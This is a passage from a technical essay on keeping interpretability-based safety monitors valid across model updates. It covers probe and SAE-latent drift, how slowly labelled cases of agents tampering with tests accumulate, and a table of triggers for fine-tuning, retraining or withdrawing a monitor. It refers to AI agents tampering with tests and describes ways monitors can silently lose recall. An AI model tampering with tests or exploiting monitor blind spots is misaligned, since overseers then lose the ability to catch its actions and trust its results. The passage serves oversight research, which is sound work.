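These alarms also go off when nothing is wrong with the tool. If a "test-tampering" latent starts firing twice as often, its meaning may have changed, or the new model may be tampering twice as often, and someone has to read examples to find out which. In Tsatsos's experiments, the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 30° to 35° during distillation, but the probes' AUROC hardly changed. A large shift is therefore a reason to test a probe, but it doesn't prove that the probe has failed.

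Monitoring the firing rate of every latent would produce too many alarms. With 32,768 latents and a threshold of three standard deviations, chance alone would trigger about 88 alarms a day, assuming normally distributed rates. It seems better to set individual alarms only for safety-relevant latents and to summarise the rest in one number, such as the share of latents whose rate has doubled or halved.

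### Why live labels arrive late

Measuring recall directly would settle most of these questions, but collecting enough labelled cases takes time. Suppose a company has 10,000 agent runs a week, ten of which contain test-tampering. The team would need about 200 cases from before the change and 200 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a probe's recall from 90% to 80%, using a statistical test with a 5% false-positive rate. Even if reviewers found every case, collecting the second group would take 20 weeks.

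If reviewers mostly read flagged runs, the probe's recall estimated from their labels will also be too high. Reviewing a random 1% of runs would avoid this bias but would find about one case every ten weeks.

A team can replay old labelled cases through the new model and learn the same day whether the probe still works on them. But the old model wrote those transcripts, and the new one may tamper differently. The team can also add staged cases in which the new model writes its own replies, as long as someone checks that it did tamper.

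### When to fine-tune, retrain or withdraw

It is best to agree on triggers before an update, because the pressure to keep using a familiar tool is strongest just before a release. The exact limits depend on the tool's job, but a reasonable set would be:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The model was only quantized | Spot-check the frozen set |
| Any fine-tuning of the model | Run the whole frozen set before release |
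| Most of the added error comes from the model | Fine-tune or realign the tool using existing text |
| Most of the added error comes from traffic | Collect new text, then fine-tune |
| Fine-tuning doesn't restore the score, or the base model is new | Retrain the tool from scratch |
| Recall is below the level in the safety claim, or nobody can measure it | Withdraw the tool from that claim |

The first two rows follow Duan's recommendations. He also trained a model to predict, before any testing, which probes an update would damage. When a team could re-test only 30% of the combinations, using these predictions to choose them found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler methods. He recommends using the predictions to decide what to test first, not to replace testing.

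Retraining an SAE may lose latents that people have already labelled. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) classified latents by whether they reappeared when training started from different random weights. Only 15% did so after 50 million training tokens, compared with 76% after 1 billion. Fine-tuning keeps the existing latents, but the feature-drift results suggest that their labels still need checking. Fine-tuning may also add few new concepts, as in the textbook experiments. Training a crosscoder on the old and new models is one way to look for concepts that the SAE lacks.

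### Keeping up with releases

The four ChatGPT models in the Deployment Simulation study came out about two months apart on average. Tsatsos notes that each of his four open base models had at least two successors within months.

Most of the computing fits easily into two months. A two-by-two test with 2,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens from each period requires processing 8 million tokens. At the speed Goodfire reached on a trillion-parameter model, that takes about ten minutes on one eight-GPU node. Collecting 5 million activations to fine-tune an SAE would take six minutes, and collecting 800 million to train a new one would take about 16 hours. Very large dictionaries need more data, and long agent runs take more time per token.

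Verbalizers take more compute to train. *Activation Oracles* used 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used 576 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning stage of their verbalizer for Gemma-3-27B. A frontier model would require much more, so it is realistic to reuse a verbalizer across small updates and train a new one only for major releases.

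Labelling can't be finished between model releases. If 200 live cases take 20 weeks to arrive, the company will have replaced the model at least twice before it can measure the probe's recall on the first version. A team on this schedule has to rely on replayed and staged cases at release, and state that the probe's recall on live traffic is still unknown.
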